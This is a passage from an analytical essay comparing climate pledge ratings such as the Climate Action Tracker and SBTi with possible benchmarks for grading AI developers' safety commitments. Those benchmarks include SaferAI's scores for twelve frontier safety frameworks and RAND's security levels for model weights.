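The grade may differ against the other benchmark, modelled domestic pathways. If Country A's pathways allowed 560 Mt for 1.5°C and 720 Mt for 2°C, its 700 Mt target would be rated "Almost sufficient". Rich countries usually rate better against their domestic pathways than against their fair shares, as Japan did in 2021, and the tracker's team expects them to pay for cuts abroad to make up the difference. Poorer countries such as Ethiopia tend to meet their fair shares easily but to need outside help to follow their domestic pathways. The team averages the marks into one overall grade. The Climate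 Action Tracker's *CAT rating methodology* attaches no warming figure to that grade because it combines several different things.

### Pledges that don't fit the scale

Many NDCs are not a single number for 2030, so the Climate Action Tracker has rules for turning them into one:

- If a government gives its target as a range, the team usually grades the weaker end, because that is all the government has committed itself to. If the range comes from uncertainty about what the target means in tonnes, the team uses the middle.
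- If a pledge depends on foreign support, the team compares it with the modelled domestic pathway. It compares the unconditional pledge with the fair share range. If there is no unconditional pledge, projected emissions under current policies take its place.
- If a government doesn't say whether it will make the cuts at home or abroad, the team assumes that it will make them at home.
- If a government has announced a new target but not submitted it, the team may grade it if it judges that the government is unlikely to back out.
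- If a target is for some other year, the team estimates an equivalent for 2030.
- If a target counts the carbon that forests absorb, the team estimates what it would be without them, because forest removals vary greatly from year to year and fires or logging can reverse them.

Grading a range at its weaker end instead of its middle can change the grade. Suppose Country A emitted 1,200 Mt in its base year and promised to cut emissions by "30 to 40%", to between 720 and 840 Mt. The team would grade the weaker end, 840 Mt, as "Highly insufficient". If the range came from uncertainty instead, the team would grade the middle, 780 Mt, as "Insufficient". The government could get the better grade by committing to 40%, which the raters also want.

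Before September 2021 the team had harsher rules for some cases. A government with only a conditional pledge received a rating one category lower than it would have for an unconditional pledge of the same strength. A country that withdrew its NDC, or formally declared that it intended to, was automatically rated "Critically insufficient", because the team took withdrawal as a sign that the government planned to let emissions grow without limit.

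### Mixing rival ideas of fairness

The same-effort test ensures that the thresholds add up to the right total, but it can't ensure that they divide the total fairly. Most criticism of the tracker concerns the fairness of that division.

Dooley, Holz and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical choices behind quantifications of fair contributions under the Paris Agreement*, reviewed sixteen effort-sharing studies. They concluded that ten presented moral choices as neutral, and they gave the Climate Action Tracker as a prominent example of work that mixes incompatible principles. The group, which included the philosophers Peter Singer and Henry Shue, did not object to all mixing. Someone who thinks that past emissions and wealth both matter can sensibly weight them equally. But a guarantee that poor people can reach a decent standard of living contradicts "grandfathering", which gives countries future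 emissions in proportion to their present ones. Nobody has an argument for a point halfway between these two principles, so it can't be treated as a moderate theory of fairness.

Dooley and colleagues found grandfathering inside the "staged" category, where allocations start near current emissions and gradually become more equal. This could matter because a more lenient top end of a country's range raises all of its thresholds. In the tracker's account of its old method, the staged studies helped to set the lenient end of Singapore's range for 2050, while the studies based on capability set the strict end, below zero.

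The effect can be large, because the thresholds depend only on the two ends of the range. Suppose that six of the seven categories put Country A's fair emissions between 400 and 550 Mt, and the staged category puts them at 1,000 Mt. Each category has a seventh of the weight, or 14.3%, so the 5% cut does not remove the staged category. The range is still about 400 to 1,000 Mt, and the 2°C threshold is still 640 Mt. A target of 600 Mt would then be rated "Almost sufficient", though it is above the fair emissions under six of the seven categories.

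Removing the lenient studies would change how the world total is divided among countries, but not the total itself. If the top of Country A's range fell from 1,000 to 850 Mt, its 2°C threshold would fall from 640 to about 622 Mt, and Country B's would rise from 180 to about 198 Mt. So Country B has a direct interest in which studies the raters accept for Country A.

The Climate Action Tracker's older method page partly answers this criticism by describing the range as an alternative to "deciding what is fair". Readers could look up the allowances for each category on the country pages and use the one they agreed with. The 2021 revision also answers part of the criticism. Dooley and colleagues complained that the method excluded whole ethical positions as statistical outliers, and the old version did drop the highest and lowest categories for each country. The new version cuts at most 10%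 of the total weight, less than each category's 14.3%, so it can't exclude a whole category.

But equal weights are also a moral choice. Capability appears in three of the seven categories, so merging two of those three would reduce its influence and increase that of every other principle. The Climate Action Tracker also acknowledges that it leaves out some views, including fairness between generations and the idea that a country is responsible for emissions from the goods it consumes as well as those it makes. The criticism therefore refutes any claim that the range is neutral. It does less to undermine the grades of countries whose targets lie above the whole range, since none of the studies left after the cut would support those targets.

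### Starting from today's emissions

Most effort-sharing studies draw a smooth line from a country's current emissions to its fair level. *Effect of discontinuous fair-share emissions allocations immediately based on equity* (Robiou du Pont, Dekker and colleagues, 2025) argues that this rewards countries for having done little, and that the reward grows with each update.

In a hypothetical case, a country emits 500 Mt, its fair level is 100 Mt, and a study gives it twenty years to reach that level in equal steps. If the path starts in 2015, the country's allowance for 2030 is 200 Mt. If its emissions stay at 500 Mt and researchers restart the path from 2020, the allowance rises to 300 Mt. Restarting from 2025 raises it to 400 Mt. A 2030 target of 350 Mt is therefore 150 Mt too high by the first calculation but 50 Mt below the allowance by the last, even though the government has changed neither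 its emissions nor its target.

The researchers' solution is to allocate emissions by fairness immediately, whatever a country emits now. They tried two formulas. One shares out future carbon removal according to GDP, then divides the remaining emissions so that every country ends up with equal emissions per person since 1990. The other gives larger emissions allowances to populous and poor countries and assigns removal according to past emissions. Under both formulas, the allowances of the United States, Canada and Australia are below zero before 2035. When the researchers ranked G20 countries by how far their pledges fall short, adding a twenty-year transition from current emissions moved Canada and Australia nine places down the list, and the United States and South Korea eight.

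Robiou du Pont and colleagues point out that the studies the Climate Action Tracker combines start in different years and aim for different levels of warming. Their own results are stricter than the tracker's fair shares for the G7, China and South Africa, and more lenient for India. One of the four authors is affiliated with Climate Analytics, which helps produce the tracker.

Since 2021, the Climate Action Tracker has used the modelled domestic pathway to assess what a country can do at home. A country can also meet its fair share by paying for cuts elsewhere, so the fair share range no longer needs to be feasible on the country's own territory. This weakens the argument for a smooth line, which is that no country can cut its emissions to the fair level overnight.

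Under the new formulas, most countries' pledges are either in line with 1.5°C or not even in line with 4°C. Robiou du Pont and colleagues attribute this to today's extreme inequality, and they may well be right. But on a five-grade scale, most countries would then get the top or bottom grade, and a government that improved a very weak target by a third might see no change in its grade. Switching would therefore have a practical drawback for raters who want to encourage improvement, even if the new formulas are fairer.

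### Choices that the grade hides

A fair share also depends on technical settings that few readers of a grade will see. *Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets* compares three groups of them: scientific uncertainties, such as how strongly the climate responds to emissions; global strategies, such as the choice of temperature limit; and principles of fairness. It uses Sobol decomposition, a statistical technique that measures how much of the variation in a result comes from each input. The choice of fairness principles has a large effect in the short run, but later the temperature limit and the treatment of gases other than carbon dioxide matter more. The tracker's grades concern 2030, which falls in the period when the fairness principles matter most. The study estimates that fair shares would require between $0.5 trillion and $7.4 trillion in international finance in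 2030.

The tracker's team makes its own technical choices, some of which are hard to avoid. Studies disagree even about countries' past emissions. The Climate Action Tracker puts the Gambia's 2010 emissions at about 2 Mt, while one of the studies it used puts them at 6.8 Mt. For Ethiopia, its figure is about 100 Mt, compared with almost 240 Mt in one of the tools. Under the old method, the team scaled each study up or down to match its own figures, or shifted it by a fixed amount when scaling would have changed the numbers too much. Both corrections affect the range, and neither is obviously right.

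Publishing the choices would help more than searching for a neutral set. Pelz (2025), in *Environmental Research Letters*, proposed a set of "entry points", the stages of a fair share calculation that require a decision, from interpreting the basic principles to choosing indicators and presenting the results. A government or rater that went through them in order would have to state its choice at each one. Dooley and colleagues recommend much the same, and add that calculations should inform political debate about fairness without replacing it.

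### Using the range in court

Courts can use a range like this even if it has philosophical faults. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the government to cut emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The 25% figure came from a 2007 IPCC table that summarised sixteen fairness studies as a range of cuts of 25 to 40% for rich countries. Niklas Höhne, one of the researchers behind that table, later founded the Climate Action Tracker, whose fair share range is a more elaborate version of the same idea.

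The argument for using such a range in court is that a judge can find a target weaker than almost everything researchers have called fair by weighing evidence, without making the political decision of choosing between theories of justice. This argument is strong when the target lies above the whole range, but weaker for a target like Country A's 700 Mt. The government could cite published studies that consider 700 Mt fair, and the other side would have to defend the same-effort thresholds, which one lenient category can move.

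Courts can also use a simpler test, equal emissions per person, which the European Court of Human Rights used when it commented on Switzerland's inadequate climate action, according to Robiou du Pont and colleagues. This test does not adjust for wealth or past emissions, so it is generous to a country whose wealth and past emissions are above average. If such a country's target fails even this test, the court does not need to settle what a fair share would be.

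## Choosing a benchmark for AI commitments

The Climate Action Tracker can call a target insufficient because governments have agreed on a temperature limit and models can convert that limit into tonnes of emissions for each country. AI has no equivalent benchmark. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey et al., 2026) examined thirteen AI policy documents from bodies such as the EU, the OECD and the UN and sorted their ideas of success into ten broad themes, but a rater can't measure a pledge against a theme.

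There are at least six possible substitutes:

- a maximum tolerable probability of catastrophe;
- the range of expert opinion on what counts as adequate practice;
- a published list of criteria;
- the best practice that any developer currently follows;
- the thresholds that each developer has set for itself;
- requirements that become stricter as models become more capable.

Researchers, companies or lawmakers already use most of these benchmarks in some form, but nobody seems to have compared them as AI equivalents of the 1.5°C limit.

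### A limit on the probability of catastrophe

A cap on the probability of a disaster would be the closest match to a temperature limit, and other industries already use such caps. Aviation regulators expect makers of large airliners to show that any failure that would cause a crash is likely to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission judges reactors partly by whether serious core damage is expected less than about once in 10,000 years of operation. An AI version might cap the yearly chance that a developer's models cause more than a thousand deaths.

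Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals for AI treaties and found one with limits of roughly this kind. Under that proposal, only a joint international laboratory could develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop models above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety measures existed. Both levels are qualitative, so a rater would still need a numerical threshold for each.

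Some developers have supplied half of a benchmark by defining severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's threshold is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that no developer combines severity with a probability. Without the probability, nobody can tell whether OpenAI would accept a 1% chance of thousands of deaths or only a one in a million chance.

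Even if every developer stated a limit, raters would have trouble checking whether developers were staying within their limits. Aircraft engineers measure how often individual parts fail and combine the results, so they don't have to wait a billion hours to see what fails. If a plane can fly on either of two independent systems, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Raters can't multiply failure rates this way for AI safeguards, because an attacker who finds a way past one safeguard may be able to use it against the next.

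The track record doesn't help much either. Five years without a catastrophe rule out, with 95% confidence, only yearly probabilities above about 45%. Supporting a limit of one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take roughly 30,000 catastrophe-free years. Tests of a model's abilities are more informative, but Scholefield and colleagues cite an argument that they are better at ruling out danger than at showing it. A model that can't answer hard biology questions is probably no use to someone building a biological weapon, but one that can answer them isn't necessarily useful.

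A rater who asked several experts to estimate one developer's risk might get answers from one in a million to one in a hundred, and the grade would depend on which expert the rater believed. For now, it is more practical to check whether a developer has stated a severity and a probability at all. A published number would also make it obvious if the developer later relaxed it.

### What experts consider adequate

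An AI rater could also adapt the Climate Action Tracker's fair share range. It could collect experts' views on how strong a particular safeguard should be, give each group of experts equal weight, and cut off the extremes.

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, used data close to what such a range would need in its report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, asked them how feasible various attacks were, and held workshops where the experts could challenge each other's answers. The report's scores are not strict averages, since some experts gave ranges or only comments. The researchers describe the scores as a rough centre of expert opinion.

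The choice of experts matters as much as the choice of fairness studies does in climate ratings. Of RAND's 32 interviewees, 14 (44%) worked at frontier AI companies. They made up two of the six groups, so a rater who followed the Climate Action Tracker and weighted the groups equally would cut their share to 33%. The share of the two insider-threat specialists would rise from 6% to 17%. Neither weighting is obviously right, but the rater has to choose one before seeing the results and publish that choice.

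The bigger difficulty is that AI has no equivalent of the temperature pathway that the Climate Action Tracker's same-effort test uses to set grade thresholds within the range. Suppose that, after trimming, expert views on the protection a certain model needs run from level 3 to level 5 on some scale. A rater can fairly criticise a developer that promises level 2, because no mainstream expert would defend it. But a developer that promises level 3 can cite experts who agree with it, and the rater has no good reason to demand level 4 just because it is in the middle. Doing so would repeat a mistake that Dooley and colleagues found in climate ratings, which is to treat the halfway point between rival views as a moderate view.

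Expert opinion is therefore most useful for identifying promises that fall below the whole range. Even this may work less well for the most dangerous models, where the range would probably be widest, because RAND's experts agreed much less about what the best-resourced states could do than about what ordinary criminals could do.

### Scoring twelve frameworks against a list

A published list of criteria can serve as a benchmark without a probability or a range. The Net Zero Tracker's starting line is one such list. The most thorough AI example is a December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues, then at SaferAI, which scored the frameworks that twelve companies had published after signing the Seoul commitments.

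Their 65 criteria come from a 2025 paper led by Siméon Campos, who is also one of the study's authors. It adapts risk management practices from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification:** how the developer finds out what could go wrong, including dangers that nobody has yet listed.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk the developer will accept, and which measurements would show that a model exceeds it.
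- **Risk treatment:** the safeguards, and how the developer monitors whether they still work.
- **Risk governance:** who makes the decisions, who can challenge them and who audits them.

Each company received 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on every criterion. Zero means the framework does not address the criterion, 50% means a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% means the highest possible standard. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than one that it "may". One researcher first scored three dimensions and another scored governance, then two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. The team published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores.

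| Developer | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
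| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Eight of the twelve developers scored 20% or below, and none exceeded 50% in any dimension. The companies did best on describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, where ten scored at least 50%. They did much worse on the following:

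- Nine scored zero on looking for previously unknown kinds of risk, and the other three scored no more than 10%.
- None scored above 22% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.
- The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%.
- Seven scored zero on internal audit.
- All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

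Promises to halt development were also weak. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI shared the best score, 50%. For example, OpenAI promised to stop developing a model that reached a critical threshold but did not say whether it would withdraw one already on the market.

These scores describe documents as they stood in 2025. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy. Version 3, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues also take the frameworks at face value. A company may do better in practice than its score if its document is vague but its staff are careful, or worse if it ignores a good document.

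The researchers also acknowledge that they checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. The criteria therefore mostly measure integrity, as the Net Zero Tracker's do, though a few, such as those on halting development, relate to ambition.

The choice of list can change the ranking. In the SaferAI study, Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind. The website AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also rated Google DeepMind higher. Both also consider evidence outside the frameworks, such as safety research and model cards. Stelling and colleagues counted only frameworks because a model card shows what a company did on one occasion, not what it has promised to keep doing. That makes sense for rating commitments, but a reader who wants to know which company is safer would need the other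 evidence.

SaferAI also had a stake in one of the results. It had contributed to writing G42's framework, which the study discloses in its footnotes. G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, and had the second-highest governance score. A framework written with SaferAI's help very likely resembles SaferAI's idea of a good one. That influence may have been beneficial, and anyone can check the scores against the published quotations, but the account of the scoring process describes no special arrangement for G42. A rater that helps a company write its commitments should ask someone else to score them, or at least publish the results with and without that company.

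### Why a peer ceiling is not a safety standard

Stelling and colleagues calculated the peer ceiling in the last row of the table by taking the highest score any developer achieved on each criterion and combining these scores with the usual weights. Suppose there were two equally weighted criteria. If Developer A scored 75% and 10%, and Developer B scored 25% and 50%, their overall scores would be 42.5% and 37.5%, but the ceiling would be 62.5%, the average of 75% and 50%.

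The real ceiling of 54% is three times the median. This is a useful answer to a developer that calls stronger commitments impractical, because another company has already published each of them. The dimensions may also need different remedies. In governance, the ceiling is 75% and the median 20%, so good practices exist but most companies haven't adopted them. In risk analysis, the ceiling is only 39%, so better methods may have to be invented first.

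The argument has limits. Companies behind the leaders in model capabilities hold the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues point out that these companies may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to keep them. Also, no single company has shown that it can keep all the best promises at once.

More fundamentally, a peer ceiling measures what is customary, and a whole industry's customs can be inadequate. No developer promises not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports, so the ceiling for that criterion is zero, and a company that makes no such promise matches the best of its peers. A US appeals court dealt with the same problem in 1932, when it held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios to receive weather warnings, even though tugs did not customarily carry them.

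The ceiling can also move for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior executive responsible for its policy, and no other company scored above 25%. If Anthropic abolished the post, the ceiling on that criterion would fall to 25%, and every other company would appear closer to best practice without having changed anything.

Scoring errors push the ceiling up. If all twelve companies deserved 25% on a criterion, but a scorer mistakenly gave 50% one time in ten, there would be a 72% chance that at least one company got the higher score and set the ceiling. Careful reviewing reduces the problem, but taking the highest of many scores always favours generous mistakes. The G42 connection also matters here, because G42 alone holds the top score on at least three criteria, which cover how secure the weights should be, having a management committee for AI risk, and outside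 audits. On the committee criterion, the next best company scored only 25%.

Peer comparison has an additional danger for AI, because several companies already use it to set their own obligations. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without them, and Google DeepMind has comparable provisions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends such flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful companies. That disadvantage is a real problem for a company, but a rater has no competitors to keep up with. If the rater also judged companies only against each other, its ratings would not reflect a decline in standards across the whole industry.

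### Holding developers to their own thresholds

Most of the policies METR compared contain capability thresholds that the companies set themselves. A major advantage of using these as the benchmark is that a developer can hardly call its own standard unfair. California takes this approach in SB 53, its transparency law for frontier AI, which provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. However, Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

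Such a benchmark works best with a specific threshold. OpenAI's threshold for models that themselves improve AI is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Someone with access to the company's records could check whether that had happened. Google DeepMind once used a similar figure, doubling the pace of 2020–2024, but later replaced it with "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which is much harder to check.

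A developer's own threshold is nearly useless as a measure of ambition because the developer can move it. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues cite an AI Lab Watch finding that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. The final framework, released in August, no longer contained them. xAI may have had good technical reasons for the change, but a rater who used only the current thresholds would have found nothing wrong.

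### Requirements that rise with capability

A benchmark could instead set requirements according to how dangerous a developer's models are, and measure whether its safeguards are proportionate to their capability. This would suit most AI promises, which are conditional, and would treat smaller developers more fairly than the list of 65 criteria. Cohere's score of 8% would be alarming for a company with one of the world's most capable models, but it is much weaker evidence of a problem at a company whose models cannot do serious harm.

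The easiest benchmark to use is the amount of computation needed to train a model, which regulators can measure and which tends to rise with capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Scholefield and colleagues found that treaty proposals begin regulating models at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, so the strictest threshold is a ten-thousandth of the most lenient.

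Computation is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. If the computation needed to reach a given capability halved each year, a model that takes 8 × 10^25 operations to train today would take 10^25 in three years. It would then be at the EU threshold despite being just as dangerous. Some researchers therefore want thresholds revised every couple of months.

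Basing requirements directly on dangerous capabilities avoids this problem but brings back the difficulty of measuring those capabilities. Someone also has to decide which safeguards each capability requires. If the developer decides, it is again rated against its own threshold. A rater making that decision needs a scale of safeguards that other companies would recognise. Such a scale exists for protecting model weights, but for few other areas of AI safety.

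### Grading a promise to protect model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can remove most of its safeguards, as Google DeepMind (2025) noted when it added security levels to its framework that February. The levels come from RAND, which defined five of them by the attackers that each should be able to stop:

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attackers who try many targets at random |
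| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and the company's own staff |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it. SL2 mostly requires applying ordinary good practice everywhere, such as strong access controls and outside security tests. SL3 also restricts how even authorised staff can interact with the weights, so that a dishonest employee can't simply copy them. SL4 requires isolated storage and hardware limits on how fast data can leave.

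RAND revised the report in June 2024, but only to correct formatting and add acknowledgments and some appendix material. The levels still appear to be current, and others have built on them. In 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out a first version of detailed requirements for the top level. In July 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues) applied the five-level approach to the know-how behind AI models, which a thief might learn in a brief conversation.

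Google DeepMind's framework is a good test case because it uses RAND's scale. Its April 2026 version recommends "Security Level 2+" for a model that could give enough help with major cyberattacks to cause severe harm. SL2+ is Google DeepMind's own category, which adds measures to SL2 against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. RAND's definition of SL3 includes these attackers, but Google DeepMind says only that the added measures "may include" steps such as dedicated insider-risk teams and advanced attack simulations. A rater who credits only completed levels would therefore count the promise as SL2.

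Its mark depends on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Standard | Mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peers | The best security goals in the twelve frameworks, G42's, which scored 90% | 75%, near the top |
| Expert | SL5 | Three levels short |
| Capability, as the company judges it | SL2+ | Met |
| Capability, judged by the likely attacker | SL4 | Two levels short |

The peer mark comes from Stelling and colleagues, who scored how well each framework defines the security it aims for. Google DeepMind did well partly because it linked dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels. Most of the others got less than 50%, and OpenAI got 10% because it did not state what would count as sufficient. Google DeepMind's mark covers its entire framework, not just the promise on cyberattacks, and the version scored came before SL2+ replaced a lower standard. Much of the high score reflects clarity, so the score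 doesn't show that SL2+ is secure enough.

The expert benchmark is IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay linked to the RAND report that calls for a national effort to bring AI systems up to SL5. Google DeepMind falls three levels short of that goal, but this rating is probably too harsh, because one essay doesn't represent a range of expert opinion and a national project is a demanding standard for a company acting alone. The RAND report itself describes how to achieve each level but doesn't settle which models need it.

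The capability benchmark needs a rule for setting the required security level. One reasonable rule, consistent with RAND's definitions, is to require protection against the strongest attacker who would plausibly want to steal the model. Google DeepMind says well-resourced state actors might be interested in a model with strong cyberattack abilities. That points to at least SL4, so the promise falls two levels short.

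Google DeepMind anticipates this objection, arguing that automated cyber-defence and changes in people's behaviour could limit the damage from a stolen model, so the benefits of higher security would not justify the harm to innovation. The argument has some merit, since defenders can use similar models to find and fix weaknesses. But it depends on defenders acting quickly enough, and a state that stole the weights would try to keep the theft secret. A rater who accepted the argument might reduce the requirement to SL3, but the promise would still be one level short.

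The same rule produces different gaps for other dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind also recommends SL2+ for models that could help people with limited resources make chemical or biological weapons. Well-resourced terrorist groups would want such a model, so the rule calls for SL3, one level higher. The company argues that the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it. This is a fair point about amateurs but not about organised groups. For a model that could fully automate the work of its AI researchers, the company recommends SL4. States would have strong reasons to make such a model a top-priority target, so the rule calls for SL5.

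All these marks assume that Google DeepMind will follow its own recommendations, but its framework also accepts any security that the company judges adequate. If a rater followed the Climate Action Tracker's practice of grading the weaker end of a range, it could not assign the company a level, because "adequate" does not correspond to any level on RAND's scale. It seems more informative to publish the mark for the recommended level with a warning that the company has not firmly committed to it.

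### A common scale without a common target

Commitments to secure model weights come closer to a shared scale than other AI commitments because every developer is trying to prevent the same event, theft of the weights, by the same potential thieves. If two companies promise SL3, each is claiming that its defences would stop the same kinds of attackers, even if the companies use different measures. Security teams can partly test this claim by hiring people to attempt a break-in.

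There is no agreed way to compare the strength of safeguards against misuse. One developer may train its model to refuse dangerous requests, while another monitors accounts for suspicious behaviour. In the scores from Stelling and colleagues, the highest for specific security measures was 74%, compared with 40% for measures against misuse. The researchers suggest this is because security teams can draw on decades of work on cybersecurity.

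RAND's scale is still much cruder than tonnes of carbon dioxide. Its levels are ordered but not evenly spaced, so a company two levels short is not necessarily twice as far from safety as a company one level short. It would be wrong to average a company's levels across models, or to treat one company's SL5 as compensation for another's SL1.

The meaning of each level may also change over time. IFP warns that AI models will increasingly help less-resourced attackers. If a criminal group can soon do what only an intelligence agency could do in 2024, an unchanged system that met SL3 in 2024 may no longer meet it. By contrast, the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide does not depend on how skilled emitters are. Raters of AI security would therefore need to date each assessment and reassess what each type of attacker can do.

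Companies can also claim a level without meeting it. RAND warned that its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and Google DeepMind commits to the goals and principles of those lists, not to the specific measures. In a separate report, RAND examined how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors enforce security standards, and concluded that requirements need to be backed by capable institutions, compliance checks and means of enforcement. AI security has some requirements but few institutions, checks or means of enforcement to back them.

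RAND's levels show how strong a promise is, but not how strong it should be. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say this explicitly in their work on know-how and leave organisations to weigh the value and potential misuse of each insight against the cost of protecting it. The levels could serve as the unit of measurement, as tonnes do in climate ratings, but they don't provide an equivalent of the temperature limit.

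### Grading before anyone agrees on acceptable risk

A critic could argue that raters have no right to set that limit either. Experts can estimate how likely a disaster is, but they have no special authority to decide whether the benefits of AI justify that risk for everyone else. Public regulators set the limits in aviation and nuclear power, and elected governments can overrule them. A private group that declared a one in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe acceptable would be making a political decision for people it had not consulted.

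AI companies are poorly placed to object when a rater decides how much risk is acceptable, since they generally make that decision themselves without outside input. Stelling and colleagues gave almost every developer zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on how much risk to tolerate. But that does not give raters the authority to decide. The objection is strongest when the rater invents a probability limit or a capability benchmark. It is much weaker when the rater checks whether a framework names a responsible executive, because people who disagree about acceptable risk can still agree that someone should be responsible.

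The Climate Action Tracker began grading governments in 2009, six years before the Paris Agreement adopted the 1.5°C goal. It graded them on fair shares alone, although governments had not agreed on what was fair, and still haven't. If raters had waited for agreement, there would have been no ratings, and each government's description of its own target would have faced less scrutiny.

The comparison is imperfect because the early climate raters had more to work with than AI raters do. In December 2009, the Copenhagen Accord recognised the scientific view that warming should stay below 2°C, and governments formally adopted that limit a year later. Scientists could also already relate emissions to warming. The raters could therefore argue that a target was too weak if the world wanted to stay below 2°C, and people could follow that reasoning without accepting the goal.

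AI raters can also make conditional claims, such as "If a model that would interest state hackers should be safe from state hackers, this promise is two levels short." Such a claim doesn't require the public to have agreed on anything. Readers who accept the condition learn something that the company's framework didn't make clear, and others can ignore the grade. But the condition has to appear with the grade, and a single letter would hide it.

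Governments could also take over the political part of this approach. If they agreed that certain models must withstand attacks by states, raters could replace their own condition with the official one and keep the rest of the method. Until then, if raters refuse to use any outside benchmark, the only standard is the developers' own thresholds, which developers can rewrite whenever a new model is about to cross them.

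## Having an outside body approve pledges in advance

The raters covered so far grade pledges that governments and companies have already published, and they don't need permission to do it. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) instead relies on companies to submit their emissions targets. Validators check each target against published criteria, and the SBTi lists it as approved if it passes. This gives companies a reason to strengthen a weak target before announcing it, but they may stay away if the criteria are hard to meet.

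The SBTi is a UK charity whose partners include the environmental group WWF and the UN Global Compact, a UN initiative for businesses. It has validated targets for more than 11,000 companies.

### From commitment to renewal

Under the current criteria, a company can start by publicly committing to set a target, and it then normally has two years to submit one. It counts its emissions and picks a method accepted by the SBTi to calculate the smallest cut it may promise. Validators at a subsidiary, SBTi Services, check that the target covers enough of the company's emissions and meets that minimum. The SBTi then publishes the target. The company reports its progress every year and reviews the target at least every five years.

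Neither the SBTi nor any validation body verifies the emissions data that companies supply, according to the newest version of the SBTi's standard (SBTi, 2026). Companies that extract oil, gas or coal cannot get targets validated until the SBTi finishes its methods for them.

### The arithmetic of a fixed yearly cut

The simplest method, the absolute contraction approach, requires a company to cut its total emissions each year by a fixed share of their starting level. For a company's own emissions (scope 1), the minimum is 4.2% a year. A company that emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2020 would have to cut 4,200 tonnes every year and reach 58,000 tonnes in 2030, a 42% reduction. If the 4.2% applied to the previous year's emissions instead, the company would still be emitting about 65,000 tonnes in 2030.

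Until April 2026, a company that started later had to make the same 42% cut by 2030. According to ACT Initiative, a rival scheme for assessing companies, a later starting year therefore meant a larger yearly cut. A company starting from 2025 had to cut 8.4% a year, and one starting from 2026 had to cut 10.5%.

The SBTi now spreads the reduction over the years left until the company's net zero date, which can be no later than 2050. From 2025 that is 25 years, so even a cut to zero would need only 4% a year. This is below the 4.2% minimum, so the minimum applies, and five years of it come to 21%. The consultancy guide Anthesis' *Navigating the SBTi’s Revised Minimum Ambition* gives the changes for a target running from 2025 to 2030:

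| Emissions | Old minimum cut | New minimum cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope 1 (the company's own) | 42% | 21% |
| Scope 2 (energy it buys) | 42% | 33.3% |
| Scope 3 (suppliers and customers) | 25% | 15% |

Suppose a company emits 60,000 tonnes directly and 40,000 tonnes through the electricity it buys. The old rule would have limited it to 58,000 tonnes in 2030, while the new one allows about 74,000 tonnes, a 26% cut from the original 100,000.

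SBTi (2026) describes this as a technical update that maintains its ambition. It argues that the old method, designed for targets set in the early 2020s, was producing "increasingly prohibitive" rates. This argument has some merit, because a company that refuses to set a target may cut nothing. According to Trellis' *After SBTi reset, some wonder if targets are still science-aligned* (2026), the steep cuts led some companies to reject the process.

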